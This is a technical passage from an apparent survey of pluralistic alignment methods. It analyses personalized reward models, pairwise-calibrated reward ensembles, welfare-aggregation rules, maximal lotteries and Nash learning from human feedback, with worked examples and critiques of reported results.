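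Ma and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion with Personalized RewardBench, which contains 2,830 pairs of answers written to meet or violate an individual user's criteria. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 75.9% accuracy on any subject without information about the user, although it had also written the answers. PAL scored between 48.8% and 51.5%, no better than guessing, but it had little data for fitting weights because there was only one question per user.

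Ma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's rank on their benchmark predicts the quality of the answers it helps to produce. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model. In the other, they trained the language model on the reward. A larger language model judged the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, compared with 0.14 or less for two earlier benchmarks. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but this is too strong because they compared only six reward models, and a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance with so few. All six were general reward models, so the tests don't show whether a better personal reward leads to better personal answers.

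### Whose data shape the components

Each user has their own weights, but the components are learned from everyone's data, and the loss function determines how much each person influences them. PAL's loss counts every comparison equally, so someone who makes 500 comparisons has as much influence on the prototypes as 100 people who make five each. LoRe divides each user's loss by $n_i$, the number of comparisons that user made, so everyone counts the same. This matters in practice because, as Chen and colleagues note, a small fraction of users supplies a disproportionate amount of the data in existing datasets.

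If there are too few components, a rare taste may not get one of its own, as can happen with the groups in MaxMin-RLHF. In the college-admissions example, a low-income student could then answer any number of questions without the system learning to mention the Pell Grant.

### Users whom the components fit badly

Cai and colleagues try to improve matters for such users with Meta Reward Modeling, which builds on LoRe's weighted sum. Each training step imitates the arrival of a new user. It starts from shared initial weights, adjusts them to a few of one user's comparisons, and measures the loss $L_i$ on that user's remaining comparisons. It then updates both the components and the initial weights to reduce this loss. To favor people whom the model predicts badly, it multiplies each user's loss by

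$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that half the users in the batch exceed and $\gamma$ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. This is a softer relative of the max-min rule, applied to losses instead of rewards.

The gains on new PRISM users were small:

| Accuracy, % | All users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
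|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| Without the extra weight on hard users | 64.5 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 52.7 |
| Without learned initial weights | 63.1 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 51.4 |

For the tenth of users it predicts worst, the model is still right less than half the time. Some of this is noise, because these users are selected by their test scores. If the model were right 65% of the time for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a tenth of users have tastes the model can't represent, and a 0.7-point gain for this group is hard to interpret.

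The extra weight may also go to careless annotators, as in MaxMin-RLHF. When Cai and colleagues focused on the hardest tenth of users instead of the hardest half, overall accuracy fell and the hardest users did no better. The developer has to choose that fraction, which means deciding how much of the majority's accuracy to risk in the hope of serving the rest.

### What a new user receives first

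Before a new user has made any comparisons, there is no data for fitting their weights, so the developer must supply defaults. Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of all existing users' weights, and compare this to what Netflix recommends to a new account. In a model like LoRe, average weights give the average of those users' personal rewards, so the new user starts with a single aggregate target.

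In the three-answer example, the average weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the default rewards are 2.4 for A, 2 for B and 2.8 for C. A new user therefore gets C, the answer that 80% of people like least. But comparisons don't determine the scale of the components. If training had instead given $R_2$ the values 0, 1 and 2, members of the small group would still rank the answers in the same order. The default rewards, however, would be 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2, so new users would get A. The default can depend on a scale that hardly matters once people have their own weights.

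Meta Reward Modeling uses its learned initial weights as the default. Training selects these weights to be easy to adjust after a few comparisons, rather than to serve people who never provide any. Those people, including anyone who asks a single question and leaves, keep the default.

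## Pairwise-calibrated ensembles: matching the shares of a divided population

PAL, LoRe and variational preference learning all require the developer to know which comparisons came from the same person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only anonymous votes. It learns an ensemble of reward functions, each with a weight. If 80% of annotators prefer one answer to another, the reward functions that score the first answer higher should have a total weight of 80%. This property is called pairwise calibration.

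### Matching the votes

For a prompt $x$, let $p^{*}(x,y,y')$ be the share of annotators who prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Let the ensemble have members $r_1,\dots,r_k$, with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that sum to one. The ensemble's own share for the same pair is

$$\hat p(x,y,y')=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y)>r_j(x,y')\big]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

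$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y,\,y'}\Big[\big(\hat p(x,y,y')-p^{*}(x,y,y')\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

with both answers drawn from the starting model. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of about 10 percentage points.

In the three-answer example, two members match the votes exactly if one has weight 0.8 and ranks the answers A, B, C, and the other has weight 0.2 and ranks them C, B, A. A single reward function that ranks them A, B, C implies that everyone prefers A to B, when the true share is 80%, so its squared error is 0.04. Calibration depends on how each member ranks the answers and not on the size of its rewards, so adding a constant to one member's rewards changes nothing, unlike in MaxMin-RLHF. For the same reason, calibration doesn't measure how much the small group values C.

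Halpern and colleagues don't sort annotators into groups, because preferences shift with context and because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. An ensemble member therefore doesn't have to represent any actual person or group.

### How many members it takes

An ensemble with one reward function per annotator would be perfectly calibrated but enormous, and the developer never sees anyone's complete preferences. For one prompt with $m$ answers, there is always a perfectly calibrated ensemble with at most $m(m-1)/2+1$ members, which is 4 for three answers and 46 for ten.

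Finding one is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find one in polynomial time, even for a single prompt with every vote share known exactly. We could also use a fast algorithm to determine which sets of vote shares a population could produce. That would be enough to solve the problem of ordering items so that as few arrows between them as possible point backward, which is known to be hard.

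Approximate calibration needs surprisingly few members. Draw $k$ annotators at random and give each one's true reward function a weight of $1/k$. For any pair, the expected squared error is then

$$\frac{p^{*}(1-p^{*})}{k}\;\le\;\frac{1}{4k}$$

The average over all pairs obeys the same bound, and at least one draw must have an error no larger than the average draw's. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires at most about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ members, or 25 for an error of 0.01 and 100 for 0.0025. These numbers don't depend on how many prompts, answers or annotators there are. The proof shows that such an ensemble exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to build one, because it relies on drawing reward functions that nobody has observed.

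Squared error also penalizes the omission of small groups only slightly. Leaving out a group with population share $s$ shifts each vote share by at most $s$, so an otherwise perfect ensemble would have an error of at most $s^2$. If 5% of the college-admissions company's customers were low-income students, an ensemble with no member representing them could have an error of only 0.0025.

### Training one member at a time

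Since an exact search is impractical, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the recorded vote shares, minimizing the squared difference between each share $p$ and $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$.
2. For each pair, compute the residual $e=p-\hat p$, the amount by which the current ensemble misses the recorded share.
3. Train a new reward model to minimize $\big(e-\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)^2$, leaving the earlier members unchanged.
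4. Refit all the weights to minimize the error, then return to step 2.

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of $e$. If every pair appears in both orders, step 3 therefore pushes the new member's probability toward $\tfrac12+e$, so the new member tends to favor answers that the ensemble underrates.

In the three-answer example, the first member ranks A, B, C. The ensemble's share is then 100% for A over B, B over C and A over C, and each residual is −0.2. The second member's target is 0.3 on each pair, so it ranks C, B, A. The best weights, 0.8 and 0.2, bring the error to zero.

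The method requires several people to judge the same pair. Many public datasets keep only the majority's choice, but Halpern and colleagues found four with the necessary information. On each, they trained up to eight reward models based on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The last column gives a lower limit on the error of any single reward function that always picks one answer, calculated from the average majority share:

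| Dataset | Pairs | Judges | Judgements per pair | Average majority share | Single-function error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% | 0.14 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% | 0.06 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% | 0.07 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% | 0.03 |

Halpern and colleagues plot the ensembles' errors on new prompts but don't list the numbers. With two to four members, the ensembles had lower errors than the best possible single function on all four datasets. The gains tapered off around six members.

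This is a weak test when people are very divided. An ensemble that gives equal weight to any reward function and its exact opposite predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. On MultiPref, this uninformative ensemble would have an error of at most about 0.07, half the single-function limit. A single Bradley–Terry model also does better if its scores are read as probabilities. In the three-answer example, its error is then about 0.006, compared with 0.04 for always siding with the majority. Halpern and colleagues treat a single reward as all-or-nothing because a policy trained hard on it nearly always gives the higher-scoring answer. But the experiments don't show that an ensemble predicts votes better than an ordinary probabilistic model.

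The measured errors also include noise from having few judges. If the true split is 80 to 20 and four judges vote, even a perfect ensemble has an expected error of 0.04. Halpern and colleagues prove that this noise adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's error, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

Halpern and colleagues had each member rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts to see whether the members differed. On MultiPref, the rank correlation between members ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. On Reddit TL;DR, the rankings were more alike. The members' top-ranked answers differed less than these numbers suggest. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, all five members shown favored cautious answers that varied mainly in tone and emphasis. All the answers came from the same starting model, which limited how much they could differ. Halpern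 and colleagues did not train policies on the rewards.

### Different populations, identical votes

Even perfect calibration leaves open who the people are. The following two populations produce the same votes, with 80% preferring A to B, 80% preferring B to C and 80% preferring A to C:

| Ranking, best to worst | Population in the example | Alternative population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80% | 60% |
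| C, B, A | 20% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 10% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 10% |
| B, C, A | 0% | 10% |

An ensemble built to match either column is perfectly calibrated, but the two ensembles can behave differently. Suppose the system picks a member at random according to the weights and gives that member's favorite answer. The first ensemble outputs A 80% of the time and C 20%. The second outputs A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. If the population is the one in the original example, the large group gets an average value of 2.6 from either ensemble. The small group gets 2.0 from the first but 1.4 from the second, which has no member with that group's ranking.

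A third calibrated ensemble gives the ranking A, B, C a weight of 0.6 and the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A weights of 0.2 each. It never outputs C. The staged training method happens to produce the first ensemble, but it would also do so if the alternative population were the real one, because the training data would be identical.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove more generally that no method using only pairwise shares can always give each answer with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. They instead work out every set of first-choice shares that fits the votes. In this example, A's share can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and B's and C's can each be from 0% to 20%. With only two answers, pairwise shares are enough because they are the same as first-choice shares.

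Halpern and colleagues acknowledge all this. They aim to find an ensemble that matches the votes, not to recover the true one, and they say that matching people's choices among larger sets would require richer data. In the example, asking people to pick the best of three answers would distinguish the populations in the table. Combined with the pairwise votes, those picks would determine the share of every ranking.

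Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one two-way choice per anonymous person can reveal nothing about the mix of tastes in a population. If half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every vote splits evenly, whatever those tastes are. One choice among three answers per person is enough to recover the mix, provided that rewards are weighted sums of known features and the answers are varied enough. In a test with three simulated personality types, two of them exact opposites, three-way choices raised accuracy for the opposite types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each, but lowered it for the third type from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the types known scored between 71% and 77%, so in practice the extra option recovered only part of the missing information.

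Pairwise calibration also assumes that a split vote reflects divided opinion rather than inconsistent choices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that anonymous forced choices can't establish this, and that up to 40% of the people behind an 80–20 vote may have no preference and pick at random. A developer can check by asking some annotators the same question twice. In an 80–20 vote, two different annotators disagree 32% of the time. Annotators would contradict their own earlier answers equally often if everyone were equally inconsistent, but never if each person held a fixed opinion. Allowing annotators to abstain would show how many have no preference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, add that one person can hold several competing priorities and may be unable to choose decisively.

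### Turning an ensemble into an answer

A calibrated ensemble doesn't determine what a model should output. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a policy for each member and using the policies in one of three ways, none of which they tested with users.

The system can get an answer from every policy and either show them all or merge them into one. Showing them all leaves the choice to the user, although the developer still decides the order. The weights stop mattering, since a policy with a weight of 0.2 gets as much space as one with 0.8. In the example, the user would see A and C but not B, which nobody ranks first. Merging requires deciding what to keep, and if a language model does the merging, its training in effect determines the aggregation rule. A merged answer about paying for college could include a sentence on the Pell Grant without making the answer much worse for anyone else,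 but merging won't help when the user needs a yes or a no.

Alternatively, the system can select the policy that best matches a preference the user has declared. This avoids choosing between people if the ensemble contains a suitable policy. But training on anonymous votes produces policies without labels, so someone has to work out what each one stands for and describe it to users. A calibrated ensemble may also lack a suitable policy. In the ensemble that never outputs C, someone in the small group can't select a policy that does. Halpern and colleagues also suggest this approach for matching a company's brand or a group's safety policy, in which case someone other than the user may make the selection.

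The remaining option is to pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. The developer chooses to use a lottery, and whose preferences each response follows is then random. Over many requests this preserves variety, which is why Halpern and colleagues recommend it for creative work. It can serve someone who asks only once badly. If the policy that mentions the Pell Grant has a weight of 0.2, a low-income student has a 20% chance of hearing about the grant, the same as a wealthy student. The proportions also hold only if each policy nearly always gives the answer its reward model scores highest, which requires a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model.

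Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these for highly contested or sensitive subjects, although they note that neutral wording can hide its own bias. The developer would then decide which subjects qualify.

### Removing unusual views

Halpern and colleagues worry that an ensemble matching a population's votes could include reward functions that endorse behavior most annotators would strongly reject. They show how to remove these functions with a limited loss of calibration.

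They give each reward function $r$ a disagreement score $\Phi(r)$, the probability that it and a randomly chosen annotator order a random pair of answers differently. Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the lowest score that any reward function can achieve. In an $\varepsilon$-calibrated ensemble, a member is an outlier if

$$\Phi(r)>\beta\,\Phi_{\min}+(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where the developer chooses $\beta\ge 2$. Outliers have a total weight of at most $1/(\beta-1)$, and the developer can remove them all while keeping the calibration error below or equal to

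$$\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\beta-1}\Big)^2$$

If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated and $\beta$ is 11, outliers have at most 10% of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most 0.01. The removal procedure uses only the ensemble, so it requires no new votes.

The guarantee is most useful when people mostly agree. On MultiPref, even a function that always sides with the majority disagrees with annotators about 37% of the time. With $\beta = 3$, a member would have to disagree more than 111% of the time to be an outlier, which is impossible. A lower $\beta$ makes outliers possible, but the theorem then allows them to hold more than half the weight.

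In the three-answer example, the ranking A, B, C has a disagreement score of 0.2 and C, B, A has a score of 0.8. With $\beta$ at 3.5, the threshold is 0.7, so the small group's ranking is an outlier. Removing it leaves only the majority's ranking and a calibration error of 0.04. In the ensemble that matches the alternative population, no member scores above 0.6, so none is an outlier, although the votes are the same. But the removal procedure can discard members that aren't outliers. It removes those that differ most from the ensemble as a whole, up to a total weight of $1/(\beta-1)$, here 40%. From the second ensemble, it would remove everything except A, B, C, so pruning brings back a single aggregate target in both cases.

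Micha's lecture slides in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment* describe the same condition in terms of voting theory. No member's ranking may have a Kemeny score much worse than the best score. A ranking's Kemeny score is the number of pairwise disagreements it has with the voters, and Kemeny's voting rule selects the ranking with the fewest. Pruning therefore depends on how far each view is from the winner of an aggregation rule.

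There are good reasons to remove some members. An ensemble trained on a few noisy votes per pair can contain rankings that no person holds, and a policy that gives dangerous advice can do harm even with a small weight. But the disagreement score counts only how often a member differs from other people, regardless of the subject. Pruning by this score would keep a member with a dangerous view on one subject and ordinary views on almost everything else, while it could remove a member with harmless but unusual tastes in every answer. A reward function for low-income students might be kept if it differed only on financial aid, but could be removed if those students also preferred a different style of answer throughout.

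Halpern and colleagues also want ensembles to be small, partly because small ones need less compute and data, and partly because they think extreme personalization can reinforce biases and create echo chambers. That concern is reasonable, but limiting the number of members excludes rare views whether or not they are harmful.

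## One policy for several groups: averages and lotteries

Sometimes a developer needs one policy that answers everyone alike, either because the user's group is unknown or because answers about facts and safety should be the same for all. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) asked how such a policy can combine several groups' rewards when comparisons only partly reveal them. They call a rule well defined if it ranks the answers the same way under every set of rewards that fits the comparisons, and they show that any such rule must be a weighted average of the groups' rewards.

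### Why the rule must be a weighted average

Let $r(y)$ be the list of rewards that the groups give to answer $y$, and let the rule $f$ turn that list into one score. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant, which made the max-min rule unstable. So for $f$ to be well defined, adding any list of constants $c$ to $r(y)$, one per group, must not change the result.

Take two answers with reward lists $a$ and $b$. The proof requires the gap between their scores to depend only on the difference between the lists:

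$$f(b+c)-f(a+c)=\psi(b-a)\quad\text{for every } c$$

Setting $c=-a$ shows that $f$ equals $\psi$ plus a fixed number. Moving from one list to another in two steps must give the same total as moving in one, so $\psi(s+t)=\psi(s)+\psi(t)$. The only continuous functions with this property are linear, which leaves

$$f(r)=\sum_u w_u\,r_u+\text{constant}$$

with a weight $w_u$ for each group $u$.

A rule can keep every ranking without keeping the gaps between rewards, as cubing a weighted average does. But a policy trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model depends on the gaps as well as the order, so the stronger requirement of keeping both is reasonable.

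The proof also assumes that there are enough answers for the groups' rewards to take any combination of values within some range, and that an answer's score depends only on the rewards for that answer. The second assumption matters more. As Shirali and colleagues note, Borda count is well defined but falls outside the theorem because it scores each answer against the others. The normalized versions of max-min also fall outside it, since they set each group's zero using its rewards for other candidates. The theorem therefore rules out max-min on raw rewards, but a developer may still use a normalized version if they accept that the list of candidates can change the winner.

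A weighted average also requires the groups' rewards to be in a common unit. Bradley–Terry sets the unit by how consistently people choose, so a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger reward gaps and more influence over the average, whether they care more or just read more carefully. If people are perfectly consistent, as in the three-answer example, any gaps that preserve their rankings fit the data, and the average is no better defined than the minimum.

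### Choosing the weights

A well-defined rule can still be unfair, such as one that gives all the weight to one group and none to the others. Shirali and colleagues favor counting every person equally and say that unequal weights need a strong justification. But they call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

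Small changes in the weights can change which answer has the highest average. In the three-answer example, C has the highest average when the large group has its true weight of 80%, but A does if that weight is above 5/6, or about 83%. A developer who took the weights from a sample of annotators in which the large group made up 84% would therefore pick A instead of C.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference between averaging and pooling with summaries of three lengths and three groups of equal size:

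| Summary | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Value to group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The average ranks the short and long summaries tied for first. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the medium one first, which Shirali and colleagues describe as promoting mediocrity. The effect is tiny if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, because the medium summary then wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two. If people always picked the summary they valued more, it would win two thirds of those comparisons.

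Whether this counts against pooling depends on the goal. A short or long summary has no value for two of the three groups, while the medium summary has some value for all of them. The max-min rule would also choose the medium summary, if we take the table's values at face value. The example shows that pooling and averaging differ, but it gives no reason to prefer the average.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar difference in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric model the next time they bought a vehicle. They divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who chose neither party or declined to say (7%). They inferred each group's rewards from its answers, assuming that the share of a group choosing an option is proportional to $e^{r}$.

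Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. The average's winner was "not at all likely," the Republicans' first choice and the unaffiliated group's second. Shifting a fifth of the comparison probability from some options to others changed Borda's winner. The average stayed the same because it doesn't depend on how often each option appears in comparisons.

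The survey is an odd stand-in for preferences about a language model, because respondents were describing their own plans, not the answers they wanted other people to hear. The method also treats each party as one person who is undecided between the options, which hides disagreement within the party. Averaging the logarithms of the shares ranks options by their geometric mean, so an option that one group almost never picks ranks low even if it is very popular with other groups.

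The example isn't typical either. Shirali and colleagues report that Borda count and the average gave matching rankings for most of the survey questions, possibly because the parties often answered alike. They also found that changing how often each option appeared in the comparison set could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions in 19 surveys, and the top choice for 136.

### What comparisons can reveal

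Anonymous comparisons aren't enough for a developer to learn a weighted average. Suppose people choose with the usual Bradley–Terry inconsistency, and 73% of choices favor the first of two answers. Everyone could value the first answer 1 point more, or 80% of people could value it 2.36 points more while the other 20% value the second answer 20 points more. Both populations produce the same votes, but the average favors the first answer by 1 point in the first population and the second answer by about 2 points in the other.

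Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any continuous relation between rewards and choices. Their simplest argument dilutes a population with completely indifferent people. If we multiply everyone's rewards by 100 and add enough indifferent people that the original members make up 1% of the total, the average reward for each answer stays the same, but 99% of the votes become coin tosses. With further dilution, populations whose averages give opposite rankings produce votes arbitrarily close to 50–50, so no method can guarantee the right ranking from an amount of data that depends only on the averages.

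Egalitarian rules face the same obstacle. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but max-min and a rule that multiplies people's utilities both rank the first answer higher. With one comparison per annotator, the vote is 50–50, as it would be if everyone were indifferent between the two answers.

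A second comparison from each annotator adds a lot of information because it shows which choices go together. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can identify the whole mix of preferences in a population if rewards are weighted sums of known features and some mild conditions hold. They add that the time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

They conclude that a developer with this information could optimize any welfare function. Egalitarian rules need constants that comparisons never determine, as the theorem about weighted averages shows, but the linear model sets these constants by assumption. If a reward is only a weighted sum of features, an answer whose features are all zero is worth zero to everyone, so whoever designs the features sets the zero point for every group.

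The rules therefore need different information:

| Rule | Data needed | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Anonymous comparisons | Which answers to compare, and how often |
| Weighted average | Several comparisons known to come from the same person | Weights and a common unit |
| Max-min | Several comparisons known to come from the same person | Groups, a common unit and a zero point |

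### Training on the average directly

DPO, which skips the separate reward model, in effect treats the population as one person with the average reward. If $\Delta_u$ is the gap that group $u$ sees between two answers and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap, it assumes that the share of votes is $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Shirali and colleagues use a closer approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\;\approx\;\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta_u]$$

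The variance measures how much people disagree about this pair. A developer can't estimate it from anonymous data, but can estimate it from pairs of comparisons made by the same person, without knowing anything else about that person.

In a simulation with 40 possible answers and three groups of equal size, ordinary DPO favored answers in the middle, while the policy with the best average reward favored answers on either side. The correction moved DPO toward the better policy. It worked best at a strength above the theoretically recommended value, which suggests that the approximation leaves out a lot.

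An exact method is possible if every group labels every pair. Suppose there are $k$ equally large groups and all of them happen to choose the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each group's odds of choosing $y$ over $y'$ are $e^{\Delta_u}$. Multiplying the odds adds up the gaps, so

$$P(\text{all choose } y \mid \text{all agree})=\sigma\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)=\sigma(k\bar\Delta)$$

The unanimous votes thus depend only on the average gap. A developer can fit DPO to those votes, with the scale adjusted by $k$, and discard the non-unanimous ones. With unlimited data, this finds the policy that is best for the average reward, a property statisticians call consistency.

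The drawback is that this method wastes data. If each of four groups is equally likely to choose either answer, only one pair in eight gets a unanimous vote. With ten groups it is one in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups and Bradley–Terry choices, every consistent loss function of this kind must ignore all the pairs on which the groups disagree. In the three-answer example, the two groups disagree about every pair, so there would be no unanimous votes to learn from.

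They also tested the exact method on Llama 3 8B, using HH-RLHF relabelled for three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous votes raised the policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs, and a reward model's agreement from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, they kept drawing new labels for each pair until all three groups agreed. Every pair therefore got a usable label, so the experiment did not show the drawback that the theorem describes.

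The theorem applies only to methods that fit the policy directly. A developer can avoid it by training a separate reward model for each group, averaging their scores and using the averages to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This method uses all the data and is consistent if the groups' rewards can be learned. But it shares the drawbacks of MaxMin-RLHF, including the need for a reward model for every group and poor estimates for small groups.

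### Maximal lotteries

A weighted average always produces a ranking, but majority votes may not. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the usual reward models rule out cycles, which may well occur in real preferences. Cycles can arise even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose 35% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, 33% rank them Y, Z, X, and 32% rank them Z, X, Y. Then 67% prefer X to Y, 68% prefer Y to Z, and 65% prefer Z to X. Whichever answer a system gives, there is another that about two thirds of people would prefer.

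A maximal lottery deals with this by choosing at random, with carefully set odds. Let $M(y,y')$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if it at least ties, on average, with every other lottery $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every } q$$

Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. The lottery is the optimal strategy in a game where two players each name an answer and the more popular one wins. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margins are 0.36 for Y over Z, 0.30 for Z over X and 0.34 for X over Y, so the lottery gives X 36% of the time, Y 30% and Z 34%.

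These odds don't represent groups in proportion to their size. More people rank Y first than Z, but Z comes up more often. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always gives that answer, even if its majorities are only 51%. In the three-answer example, A wins each vote by 80 to 20, so the lottery gives A every time and the small group never gets the answer it prefers. The weighted average gives C when each person has equal weight. A maximal lottery randomizes because the majorities conflict, so it doesn't protect a minority that loses every vote.

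Its advantage over Borda count is that it doesn't depend on how often each answer appears in comparisons. In the colour example, blue wins with or without green. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the outcome either, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to language models. In place of a reward model they use a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it never has to give an answer a score of its own, it can represent cycles. The policy then plays a game against a rival policy:

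$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Both policies pay the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalties also ensure that the game has exactly one equilibrium, a point at which neither player can gain by changing strategy.

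There are too many possible answers to solve the game exactly, so training approaches the equilibrium step by step. The policy and its rival each produce an answer, the preference model estimates which one people would prefer, and an update makes the policy more likely to win. The rival usually comes from earlier versions of the policy. Munos and colleagues add that if people are available to judge answers during training, their choices can replace the preference model, which removes any bias the model would introduce.

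### How much average welfare a method can lose

Since anonymous comparisons can't identify the best average, the next best thing is a limit on how far a method falls short of it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest average utility any policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

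A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people could get half the average utility they might have had. Both policies must stay within the same distance of the starting model. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(y')))$, so a large $\beta$ means people nearly always pick the answer they value more.

The bound for Nash learning has a short proof. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Let $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$ be its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Then for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

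$$\sigma(\beta(u-v))-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\big(\tfrac14 u-\ell v\big)$$

A Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and answers therefore gives $0\le\tfrac14\bar u_{\text{Nash}}-\ell\,\bar u_{\text{best}}$, so

$$\frac{\bar u_{\text{best}}}{\bar u_{\text{Nash}}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{4\ell}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

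No method can guarantee better if each person makes only one comparison. To show this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority slightly prefers every other answer to that one. They choose the group sizes so that every vote is 50–50. The minority's favorite has by far the highest average utility, but the votes can't be used to identify it.

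For ordinary RLHF without a drift penalty, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of the Nash figure. The formulas give these values:

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning | Ordinary RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

RLHF's true worst case lies between the last two columns, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about twice the Nash figure. Both guarantees get worse as people become more consistent, because perfectly consistent choices reveal only rankings. People contradict themselves more often when they care less, so when they are sometimes inconsistent, the vote shares also carry some information about how strongly they feel.

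The gap widens when the policy has to stay near its starting model. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. In the proof, nearly all the comparisons involve one very popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges how two other answers compare, and the policy has to choose between those two because it must stay near the starting model. If developers don't draw the two answers in each comparison independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. The Nash guarantee is the same in all these cases.

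These are worst cases, and the exponential one relies on comparing answers quite unlike those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. Halpern and colleagues list a follow-up co-written by Haghtalab, subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

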